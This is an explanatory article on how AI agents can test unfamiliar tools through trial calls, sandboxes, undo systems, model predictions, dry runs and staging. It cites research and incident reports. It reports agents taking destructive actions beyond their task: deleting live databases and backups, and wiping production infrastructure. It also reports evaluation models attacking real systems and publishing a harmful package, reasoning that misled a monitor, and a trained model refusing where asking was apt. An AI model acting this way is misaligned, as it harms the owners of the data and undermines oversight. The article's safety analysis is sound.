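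Small models trained on labelled examples did much better. After three trials, the best of them missed 4.2 per cent of malicious calls and rejected 5 per cent of harmless ones. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, the trained system missed 2.4 per cent of malicious calls but rejected 25.5 per cent of harmless ones.

These figures don't estimate how common such tools are or how often a typical test fails, because Yan and colleagues constructed the episodes and deliberately made the malicious tools hard to catch. An ordinary badly documented tool isn't designed that way, so a few trials may well reveal more about it, though they may reveal less if the tool rejects the dummy inputs as invalid.

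Reading the code of a deceptive tool isn't a dependable substitute for trying it. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn each project into a tool. They point out that such code may stay dormant during initial testing. The agents read the projects but didn't run them. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the samples, and GPT-4o refused just one (0.27 per cent). Telling the most cautious model to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69 per cent. All six models are now old, and newer ones may read more carefully.

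### Getting more out of a test

An agent can learn more from a test by looking beyond the reply. Before calling `sync_contacts`, it can count the members of each list and note the latest message in the Sent folder, then check both again afterwards. Dip and colleagues recommend a basic form of this, having software read back a value after writing it, but they didn't test it. The comparison covers only places the agent thinks to check and has permission to see, so it will miss a message sent through another company's mail server.

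An agent can reveal a hidden effect by testing a tool on something it owns. If it adds its own mailbox to the address book before running `sync_contacts`, it will receive a notification and learn that the tool sends them. But everyone else in the address book will get the notification too, so the test has a high detection rate and a harm share close to 1. It becomes a good test only if the agent can point the tool at a separate address book that contains only its own mailbox.

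This trade-off is common. Valid arguments, a full list and real permissions make a test more informative because they make it more like the real call, but that also makes it more harmful. The best improvements, such as checking the Sent folder, raise $s$ without touching anyone else's data.

Varying the inputs can also help. Dip and colleagues changed the value of a filter and checked whether the count changed with it, which exposed 26 of the 28 filter names that services had ignored. Before trusting `delete_contacts(filter)`, an agent could try two different filters in the matching search tool. This test is harmless, but it's evidence about the deletion tool only if both tools handle filters the same way.

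Testing a tool with more inputs helps only if at least one of them exposes the problem. Chen and colleagues compared tools' replies with trusted replies recorded earlier, to catch tools that someone had swapped for altered copies. Eight of the altered tools gave a changed reply to at least one of the available inputs, and an exact comparison caught all eight once it used 64 inputs or more. Two others passed every time because no available input exposed the change. The comparison would also miss an effect that never shows up in a reply.

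The agent also has to act on what it finds. When Dip and colleagues showed a judge model the results of their consistency checks, it correctly flagged most of the wrong counts, but the agents reported the number anyway in 77.4 per cent of the flagged runs. Letting models answer "cannot be determined" helped some a lot and others hardly at all. Software that withheld the number worked across all the models. For a tool that changes things, the equivalent would be software that blocks the real call after a failed test.

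Finally, every extra test is another call to a tool that may be harmful. With the gains and losses of the earlier example, six trials as informative as those in Yan and colleagues' experiment would be worth about 1.0 after deducting 0.1 for each trial, if the trials themselves did no harm. Three would be worth about −15, because the agent would accept too many harmful tools. But if the six trials together did more than about 2 per cent of the harm of a real call, the agent would do better to abstain.

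## Sandboxed and simulated execution

On a live system, a more informative test of a tool is usually also more harmful. An agent can avoid this trade-off by running the tool's real code in a sandbox, where the effects stay in a copy of the system. This can reveal undocumented effects, but it requires a tool that runs on a machine the agent can copy. Otherwise, the agent can use a model to predict what the call would do. Prediction works for any tool, but it depends on what people have already written about that tool or similar ones.

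### Running the real code on a copy

Copying a whole system for every test would be slow, so many sandboxes use *copy-on-write*. The tool reads the original files, but the sandbox saves the tool's changes in a separate layer. *Sandlock* (2026) describes such a sandbox for agents. If the tool changes a file and reads it again, it gets the changed version, while the original stays the same. After the run, the user or the agent's software can commit the changes to the real files, discard them, or keep them for inspection.

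Copying the files may not be enough, because a running program also keeps data in memory. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), two popular coding agents can copy their environment only by stopping it, saving it and restarting it, which loses whatever was in memory. If `sync_contacts` keeps its queue of unsent messages in memory, the copy will start with an empty queue and may behave differently from the original. Saving the memory too is practical. *DeltaBox* (2026) lists 0.2 to 2 seconds for a snapshot of a small virtual machine that includes its memory, and less than a second to restore it.

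The sandbox also has to handle anything the tool tries to send. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction, an idea borrowed from databases, in which a group of changes either all take effect or none do. The system makes changes to files in a hidden copy and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an *outbox*. At the end, it checks everything together, then either commits the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

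Suppose a company runs `sync_contacts` on its own computers, next to the address book and the mailing lists. An agent with a sandbox of this kind could test the tool as follows:

1. It makes a copy of the address book, the lists and the running program.
2. It calls the tool in the copy with the real newsletter list and `mode="merge"`, and leaves out `notify`. Since the call can't affect the real list, the agent doesn't need a dummy one, so the call gets past the list lookup that stopped the earlier test.
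3. The tool adds the new customers to the copied list and starts sending email. The sandbox accepts each message and stores it in the outbox.
4. The agent compares the copy with the original. The list has gained 30 members and lost none, but the outbox contains 40,000 messages, one for every contact in the address book.
5. The agent discards the copy and the messages.

Nobody has received anything, and the agent now knows what the default value of `notify` does. It can repeat the test with `notify=false`, find the outbox empty, and commit the new list. Because the agent commits this result instead of calling the tool again, the test and the real call can't both take effect.

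Before committing, the agent has to check that its copy is still up to date. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that saves time by running calls in a sandbox before the agent has decided to make them. The system uses a result only if the agent later chooses exactly that call, the data the call read hasn't changed, and the call's effects would still apply. If a colleague adds a subscriber while the agent is testing `sync_contacts`, the agent should run the test again on a new copy.

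The rule for discarding changes matters too. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) uses a simple one. If $S_t$ is the state before a command $C$, and $\Delta_C$ is the change the command makes, then

$$S_{t+1} = \begin{cases} S_t + \Delta_C & \text{if the command succeeds} \\ S_t & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Rolling back only failed commands protects a coding agent from half-finished changes, but it doesn't suit a test call. If `sync_contacts` wipes the newsletter list and returns "ok", the sandbox treats the command as successful and keeps the change. A test needs a sandbox that can discard the result of a successful call.

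### How much Cordon caught

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an agent would break the rules, such as by leaking a password or deleting many files. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

In one case, an agent investigating a problem with an online checkout read a setup note and ran a routine-looking helper command. Neither the request nor the note revealed that the command changes the computer's remote login settings. Cordon ran the command on the copy, found the changed file and blocked the commit. A test call in a sandbox could similarly expose an undocumented effect, even if the command's output looked normal.

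Chen and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the rules that Cordon enforces, so its perfect score isn't an estimate of how it would do elsewhere. Cordon might also miss a hidden change when it compares files because, to save time, its snapshots skip some folders that change often. These include the folder where Git stores old versions of files.

Cordon also relies on descriptions of what each tool reads, writes and sends. It rejects tools without this information or records them as violations. This is sensible for security, but it could exclude the tools an agent most needs to test. If a company has the code for `sync_contacts`, it could wrap the tool as an ordinary command and let the sandbox monitor the tool's files.

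### Compensating for effects that have already left

Sometimes software can't hold an effect back until the end of a task. A travel agent, for example, can't confirm a hotel booking without contacting the hotel. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga* pattern for such work in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ and pairs each step with a compensating action, $C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_n$. If step $T_j$ fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

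$$T_1, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_1$$

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents. In its example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and then a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the traveller pays any cancellation fees. The software keeps booking numbers, cancellation deadlines and other details outside the models' conversation, because a model may lose track of them before it needs them.

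In one SagaLLM experiment, models had to plan a Thanksgiving dinner and then revise the plan after one guest's flight was delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive and served dinner late. To fix such errors, SagaLLM returns to a saved plan and has separate agents check the travel and the cooking. But this was a planning exercise, so "compensation" meant cancelling part of a schedule. It doesn't show whether agents can fix a real booking or a message sent to the wrong person.

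Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation on simulated customer-service tasks. It raised the average score in 7 of 18 combinations of model and subject area and lowered it in the other 11. The simplified version may have left out something that made the original effective. The scores also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

A more basic problem with using compensation for a test call is that someone has to choose the compensating action before knowing what the tool does. An agent might plan to delete the "test" list after calling `sync_contacts`, unaware that the call will also message 40,000 people, who will need an apology.

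### Trying a repair and undoing it

*STRATUS*, a 2025 paper, comes closer to using undo for exploration. Its agents find, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services, where the right repair is often unclear at first. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system saves a checkpoint before each attempted repair and records its actions. It then measures the problem's severity to decide whether to keep the repair. If it rejects the repair, an undo agent reverses the actions, and the system can try another.

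*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on two benchmarks. The approach suits problems that its measure of severity detects, such as a server that stops responding. If a repair tool left the servers healthy but also emailed every customer, the system would keep the change because the measure would not detect the emails.

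*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent itself decides when to go back. The system saves the agent's files and conversation each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and conversation from that point and adds the note, so the agent can undo a test and still remember the result.

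One example closely resembles testing the `mode` argument of `sync_contacts`. An agent had to list a set of astronomy images and leave six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which "repaired" the six files by overwriting them. An agent that continued from that point tried to recreate the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted the task 26 times and never met all the requirements. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point before it ran the program, with a note about the destructive mode. It then chose the right mode and finished the task.

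Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. They also removed one part of it at a time:

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without going back | 62.2% |
| Go back with files and conversation restored, and a note | 87.8% |
| Go back without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Go back without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Go back without a note | 51.2% |

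An agent that returned to an earlier point in its conversation without restoring its files did worse than one that never went back, even though it had a note about its earlier attempt. The conversation described the files as they were before the failed attempt, but the changes from that attempt were still there.

In these tasks, a program checked the agents' work and described to them the first mistake it found. An office agent often has no such program. It may not know that `sync_contacts` has emailed anyone, so it has no reason to go back. If it does go back, AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

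### What a sandbox can't contain

Many tools run on someone else's servers. If a mailing company provides `sync_contacts`, the code on the agent's computer only sends a request, and the company's servers do the work. The agent can let the request through, which makes it a real call, or block it, in which case the tool never runs. Snapshot systems don't change this. *Planarian* (2026), for example, saves an agent's *local* state, such as its files and running programs.

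A copy can also contain working passwords and keys. Suppose an agent copies a billing program into a sandbox with network access, along with the key the program uses to charge customers. When the agent tests the copy, the payment company receives a valid request and charges a real card. Deleting the copy doesn't refund the customer. The agent's developer should remove such keys from the copy or replace them with keys that can't reach real accounts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a person approve any action that uses credentials or the network, because the action may have consequences outside the sandbox.

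Some tools need a response from an outside system before they can continue. For example, a tool might reserve a meeting room and then put the confirmation number in an invitation. If the sandbox holds the reservation request in an outbox, the tool has no number to put in the invitation. Sending the request lets the test continue, but it also makes a real reservation before anyone has decided to commit.

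The simplest protection is to block the network, which Cordon does by default for the commands it runs. But a tool that can't reach the mail server may stop after its first attempt. The agent can then see that the tool tried to send something, but not whether it would have sent one message or 40,000. If the tool reports only "connection failed", an agent that doesn't check the record of blocked connections may learn even less.

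Blocking the network can therefore reduce the harm share λ to 0 but also lower the detection rate s. With the numbers from the earlier calculation, a harmless test is better than abstaining only if it exposes at least 82 per cent of harmful tools. A sandbox that exposes half of them would give an expected value of about −16, because the agent would then use too many harmful tools on the live system. Before relying on a sandbox test, the agent should consider which effects the test would have revealed.

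A sandbox can replace the mail server with a stand-in that accepts every message and delivers none. But someone has to build the stand-in, and it may have to respond to requests from the tool, such as a check on whether an address is valid. If the tool is unfamiliar, perhaps nobody knows which services it contacts or what responses it needs.

### Letting a model imagine the result

When developers can't copy a tool or service, they can have a language model simulate it. ToolEmu (2023), the benchmark used in the earlier experiments on permission to quit, simulates all of an agent's tools this way. Developers can use it to look for dangerous behaviour, such as a wrongful bank transfer, without moving real money or giving the agent real tools.

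In WebDreamer (2024), an agent uses predictions to choose its own actions. Before the agent clicks anything on a website, a model predicts the result of each possible action, and the agent chooses the most promising one. It always chooses one of the candidates, even if all of them are bad.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*. Their agent, WAC, also uses a *world model*, which predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. WAC's world model is a language model that describes in words the page that would follow each action. A judge model then scores the action 0 if it seems to fail at the task, 0.5 if it seems to complete part of it, and 1 if it seems to complete it. If no action scores high enough, the agent uses the judge's reasons to propose new actions.

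| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| WAC | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The improvement over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. Prediction helped more with a different model, GLM-4.5v. On 56 tasks from VisualWebArena's classified adverts site, the success rate rose from 21.4 per cent without prediction to 33.9 per cent with WebDreamer and 37.5 per cent with WAC.

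The WAC paper expresses concern about risky actions, but the method isn't designed to make test calls safe. The judge's score measures progress on the task, so an action that adds the customers to the newsletter and emails everyone else could still score 1. If no action scores high enough after a set number of attempts, WAC carries out the best one anyway, whereas an agent facing an unfamiliar tool also needs the option to abstain.

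### Plausible predictions that leave out the danger

A prediction can be right about what will happen and still omit the fact that makes the action unsafe. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) describe an agent about to install a software update. A model predicts that the installation will succeed, which is probably true, but the prediction leaves out that the update comes from an unverified source.

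WebGuard (2025) tested how well models predict the outcomes and risks of web actions. Hu and colleagues' newer benchmark, SafeWebWorld, tests whether a prediction keeps the facts needed for a decision. The model gets the user's goal, a policy, the contents of a web page and a proposed action. It predicts the result, lists the evidence that matters for safety, and decides whether the agent should go ahead, ask the user or refuse.

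People read 3,000 predictions, 300 from each of ten open models, and judged 86.1 per cent of them plausible. But on the unsafe cases, the models' answers included only 23 to 38 per cent of the decisive evidence, depending on the model. Plausibility also didn't help distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, since unsafe cases made up 80.4 per cent of the plausible predictions and 80 per cent of the whole test.

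Hu and colleagues ran some commercial models on the same 300 cases:

| Model | Unsafe actions it allowed | Asked when it should have asked | Decisive evidence it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11.3% | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 87.8% | 23.9% |
| WebSynthesis 8B | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |

The middle column matters most for unfamiliar tools, because asking is often the right response to them. Claude Opus 4.8 asked in only 2 of the 41 cases where it should have. WebSynthesis, a small model trained to predict web pages, allowed no unsafe actions, but it refused whenever it should have asked. The ranking of the models is less informative, because the commercial ones ran with different settings. The cases also don't represent ordinary web use, where far fewer than 80 per cent of actions are unsafe.

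Training models to report the evidence didn't reliably improve their decisions. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B reported 88 per cent of the decisive evidence on the full test of 3,000 cases, up from 23 per cent. But it almost stopped asking the user questions, and the share of cases in which it correctly asked fell from 74 to 0.5 per cent. It had learned to notice danger and refuse, even when asking the user would have settled the matter.

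In these tests, the decisive evidence was on the web page, and the model only had to notice and repeat it. An agent that asks a model to predict what `sync_contacts` will do has a harder problem, because the tool's description doesn't mention email.

### Effects that the description omits

Suppose two tools have the same name, schema and description, but one only updates a list while the other also emails every contact. A model that reads only this information and the proposed call is equally likely to raise an alarm about either tool. Therefore s equals f, as it does when an agent judges the counterfeit programs by their output alone, and the absence of an alarm does not change the probability of harm. The first call in a sandbox could reveal the difference, because only one tool would put messages in the outbox.

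A good reply is that a model can draw on far more than the tool's description, so an argument called `notify` may be enough for it to predict that the call will send an email. If that prediction leads the agent to raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 5 per cent to a more reasonable 30 per cent, it will rightly leave the tool alone. WAC suggests that spelling out the consequences can help even when the same model both acts and predicts, although the evidence is weak.

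If a tool is well known, the model may know about effects that the description leaves out. For example, if someone cut the description of a popular payment service to one line, a model that had read the full manual would still know that the service emails receipts.

But knowledge of similar tools can't show whether this one is harmful. If 2 per cent of tools with a description like this hide a harmful effect, even a perfect predictor that sees only the description must estimate a 2 per cent chance of harm. In the earlier example, a real call was worthwhile only if that chance was below 0.99 per cent. The agent therefore can't justify the call by prediction alone, even if it predicts a good result. A predicted harm deserves more weight than a predicted success because it can be reason enough to leave the tool alone.

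Prediction is therefore least useful for tools the agent knows little about, such as an in-house script called `job_17` that no public manual mentions. A familiar name can make predictions worse, because the model may confidently describe a well-known product instead of a company's own `sync_contacts` tool with a similar name.

An agent can get around part of this limit by running the company's real code in a sandbox and having a language model imitate only the outside services, such as the mail server. The tool itself would then produce the messages in the outbox, so the agent would see all 40,000 even if no description mentioned email. The imitation could still mislead the agent about what happens next. If the real server refuses messages after the first 500, the tool might respond by sending those 500 again, and an imitation that accepts every message would never trigger the resending.

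## Test accounts, staging environments and dry runs

An agent can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's servers, but the service's owner can provide a safe way to try it, usually in one of three forms. A *test account* is an account on the real service whose data, money or recipients aren't real. In a *staging environment*, developers run trials on a separate installation that imitates the live system. In a *dry run*, a tool reports what it would do without doing it.

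| | Code | Data | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test account | Usually the same as for live customers | Made up | Not real | None, or only approved ones |
| Staging environment | A separate installation, ideally of the same version | Made up, or copied from the live system | Not real if the payment service is in test mode | Real if the data is a copy and nobody has blocked outgoing mail |
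| Dry run | The live tool, up to the point where it stops | Real | Real, but the tool doesn't move it | Real, but the tool doesn't contact them |

Suppose the owner of `sync_contacts` offers all three. In a test account with three invented contacts, the agent would see three notifications and learn that the tool sends them. In staging, it could see how the tool handles a full-sized address book. A good dry run would report that the real call would email 40,000 people, which the test account can't show.

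### What real test modes leave unchecked

Stripe gives each business separate keys for test and live requests. With a test key, Stripe creates a payment record but no bank moves any money. Stripe also publishes card numbers for testing, some of which always succeed while others each fail for a specific reason. An agent can use these to learn what `charge_card` returns and whether calling it twice charges the card twice.

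An agent using Stripe's test mode can't learn whether a real customer's bank would approve the charge, because the result depends on which of Stripe's published test card numbers it uses. A test payment may also have effects outside Stripe. Stripe sends the shop's software webhook notifications for both test and live payments, and a field in each shows which kind it is. If the shop has connected test notifications to its live order system, and that system ignores the field, the warehouse may ship an order nobody has paid for.

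Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual computers, accepts a `DryRun` argument on many requests. With this argument, EC2 checks whether the caller has permission to make the request but doesn't carry it out. It returns the error `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. An agent that uses a dry run before deleting a virtual computer learns whether it's allowed to delete it, but not whether the company's website runs on it. Every permitted request gets the same reply, so the dry run can't distinguish harmless requests from disastrous ones.

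Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, has a more thorough version. Its server-side dry run puts a request through the usual permission checks, fills in default values, and applies the company's own rules, which can change or reject the request. It then returns the result without saving it. This shows the agent the values of arguments it left out, which it couldn't see with `notify`. A company can connect extra programs to these checks, and some of them have side effects. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would call one of these programs unless its developer has declared it safe for dry runs, so the protection depends on that declaration being true.

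The dry run also stops before the request is saved, and saving it is what causes other parts of Kubernetes to start the programs it describes. A request can therefore pass the dry run even if its program would crash immediately or email every customer. Kubernetes also has a client-side dry run, which prints the request on the user's computer without submitting it to the server. An agent that confuses the two will overestimate how much it has tested.

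Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and databases, has a `plan` command that lists what it would create, change or destroy. To make the list, Terraform compares a description of the desired setup with a *state file*, its record of what it already manages, and checks that record against the real services. The plan may be out of date by the time someone carries it out, unless they save it and apply that exact plan. Planning can also have effects of its own, because a setup can include outside programs that Terraform runs while making the plan. These programs are supposed to change nothing, but Terraform can't guarantee this.

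A Terraform plan is also only as accurate as its state file. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev asked Claude to set up a new website with Terraform but forgot to supply the file. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and created duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process and later supplied the file, expecting Claude to finish removing the duplicates. Claude instead ran `destroy` on everything in the file, including another live website, its database of two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

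### The belief that a call stays in the test environment

Test accounts, staging environments and dry runs are safe only if the call's effects stay where the agent expects. The effects can spread further in several ordinary ways.

Staging and live systems sometimes share storage. A company may keep customers' uploaded photographs in one folder that both systems use, because a second copy would be expensive. If an agent working in staging mistakes those photographs for old test files and deletes them, they also disappear from the live website.

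Credentials can also work in both test and live environments. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a coding agent that picked up the address of a live database, without looking for it, from a settings file in its working folder. Without that file, the agent's command would have reached a database on the developer's computer and done no damage.

A tool may ignore the flag meant to make a call a test. Many programs discard arguments they don't recognise. In Dip and colleagues' experiments, for example, research services ignored a misnamed filter. If a deletion tool expects `dry_run=true` and the agent writes `dryrun=true`, the tool may delete the records and return "ok". The agent should at least check that the flag is in the tool's schema, although even a documented flag may not work.

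A staging system may contain real email addresses. Developers often fill staging with a copy of the live data because tests on made-up data miss too many problems. If nobody has replaced the addresses or blocked outgoing mail, a test newsletter goes to the real subscribers.

The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how sure an agent needs to be that a test call will stay in the test environment. Suppose the call does no harm there but does as much harm as a real call if it reaches the live system. The harm share λ is then the chance that it reaches the live system. In the earlier example, testing was better than abstaining only when λ was below about 0.08, so the agent would have to be more than about 92 per cent sure.

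### How an agent in staging deleted PocketOS's live data

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found that two sets of credentials didn't match. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, or storage disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

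The agent found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't realised that it could also delete volumes. Railway's programming interface didn't require confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups, and the most recent copy he could restore was three months old.

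The agent made this call to delete the volume as an attempted fix, not as a test. But a test call with the same token would have deleted the same data. Working in staging didn't protect PocketOS, because the token wasn't limited to staging.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane called this a confession. The explanation may be right, but it doesn't prove what caused the call, because a language model asked to explain a mistake generates a likely explanation from the record it has been given. It could produce this one whether or not such a guess led to the deletion.

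Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from his account on some points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, but accepts that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere.

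Reports on the recovery also conflict, but those of permanent loss are almost certainly out of date, because the customer and the supplier agree that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane says that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the most recent months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover them. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

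The deletion still did harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies, his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could undo the deletion themselves, although Railway could.

Customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it through Railway's website, but Railway removed the volume immediately if the request came through the programming interface. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee pointed out that the interface's documentation described the deletion as permanent. An agent that had read the documentation first would have had good reason to stop.

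The website also lets users preview changes before they take effect, but the agent's direct request bypassed this feature. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay protects customers even if an agent is wrong about which environment it is in.

### A planning command that wiped a live database

Another case, from July 2026, is closer to a test call. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that Claude Opus 5 had reset the live database of a personal website. The developer had given the agent access to the database and let it repair the structure of the tables. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure.

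A comparison in Prisma can delete data, because to work out what a version should look like, Prisma may replay the history of changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, adds that the site lost users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the history of changes was out of date and didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

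Both accounts depend on what the developer posted on Reddit, and no independent investigation seems to have confirmed them. But it is well established that Prisma could cause this kind of loss. Madden (2026) writes on Prisma's own blog, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that the older version wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Madden was promoting a new version that has no shadow database, so he had a reason to emphasise the old version's faults. However, the old version's documentation already included a warning against using the same address for the main and shadow databases.

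If the developer's account is right, λ was far above 1. The repair might have changed a few columns, while the command run only to help plan it erased the whole database. An agent that classifies commands as "planning" or "changing" by their names would have misclassified this one.

The same mistake can happen with files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a real loss during a test of protections meant to prevent it. Such a test should use files nobody needs, on a computer that holds nothing else. Cleaning up can be dangerous too. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

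### Security exercises connected to the real internet

In those cases, an agent had to infer whether it was working on a test system. In several security evaluations, the developers explicitly told the model, but the information they gave was incorrect.

AI companies measure how well their models can attack computer systems so that they know what safeguards to build. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during such exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing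 company.

These cases show what models do when a trusted description of their environment is false. They weren't test calls either, though, because the models were told to attack as part of the exercise.

| Model | What it concluded about the environment | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but it must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
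| Claude Mythos 5 | Publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, and later, the target was real | Gained access to a company's system, then stopped |

Anthropic found these three cases among 141,006 evaluation runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

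In July, Anthropic had explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The later assessment withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. It also concluded that Anthropic should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's explanation.

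The research model's case is the most relevant to an agent that wants to check its surroundings. The model spent a long time investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence it gathered suggested that it was, but the model concluded that it was inside a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped immediately. This was partly luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

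Anthropic also showed the outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to copies of the same model that hadn't seen the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had the same evidence, but it also had a task to finish and had been told there was no internet. This suggests that an agent could show a separate copy of the model only the raw evidence and ask it whether the environment is real. Including the agent's reasoning could mislead the copy. In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript convinced one kind of automated monitor that the environment was simulated.

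Better evidence that an environment is real doesn't always change what a model does. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

In a simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this case, so it's hard to tell how often they would do the same on a live system.

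Meta had a similar case. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and claimed that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular has acknowledged giving models internet access "unintentionally", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. In a statement to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it emphasised that this wasn't a sandbox escape. That seems a fair description of the cases Anthropic and Meta reported, but other organisations were still affected.

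### Checking where a call will go

Before making a test call, an agent should find out which system that call will reach. The PocketOS case shows that knowing where the agent is running isn't enough. The agent has to check the address it will call, the account its credentials belong to, and any storage the call will change.

An agent can often tell whether it is connected to a test system or a live one through read-only checks. Many services report which account a key belongs to, and Stripe's test keys contain "test". The agent can also compare the account number and database address with a list of live systems that the owner maintains. This comparison is better evidence than a name like `staging-db`, which somebody may have kept when the database went live.

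The contents of a database are less helpful. An order placed two minutes ago is good evidence that the database is live, but the absence of recent orders may only mean that the shop is quiet. Real customer names don't prove that the database is live, because staging often contains a copy of them.

Some tools check the database themselves before changing it. According to Madden, Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure, and a set of changes runs only if the marker matches the version the changes were written for. This catches many mistakes, but staging and live databases often have the same structure, and then the changes would run on either. To prevent such mix-ups, the marker would have to identify the environment, and developers would have to replace it whenever they copied the live database into staging.

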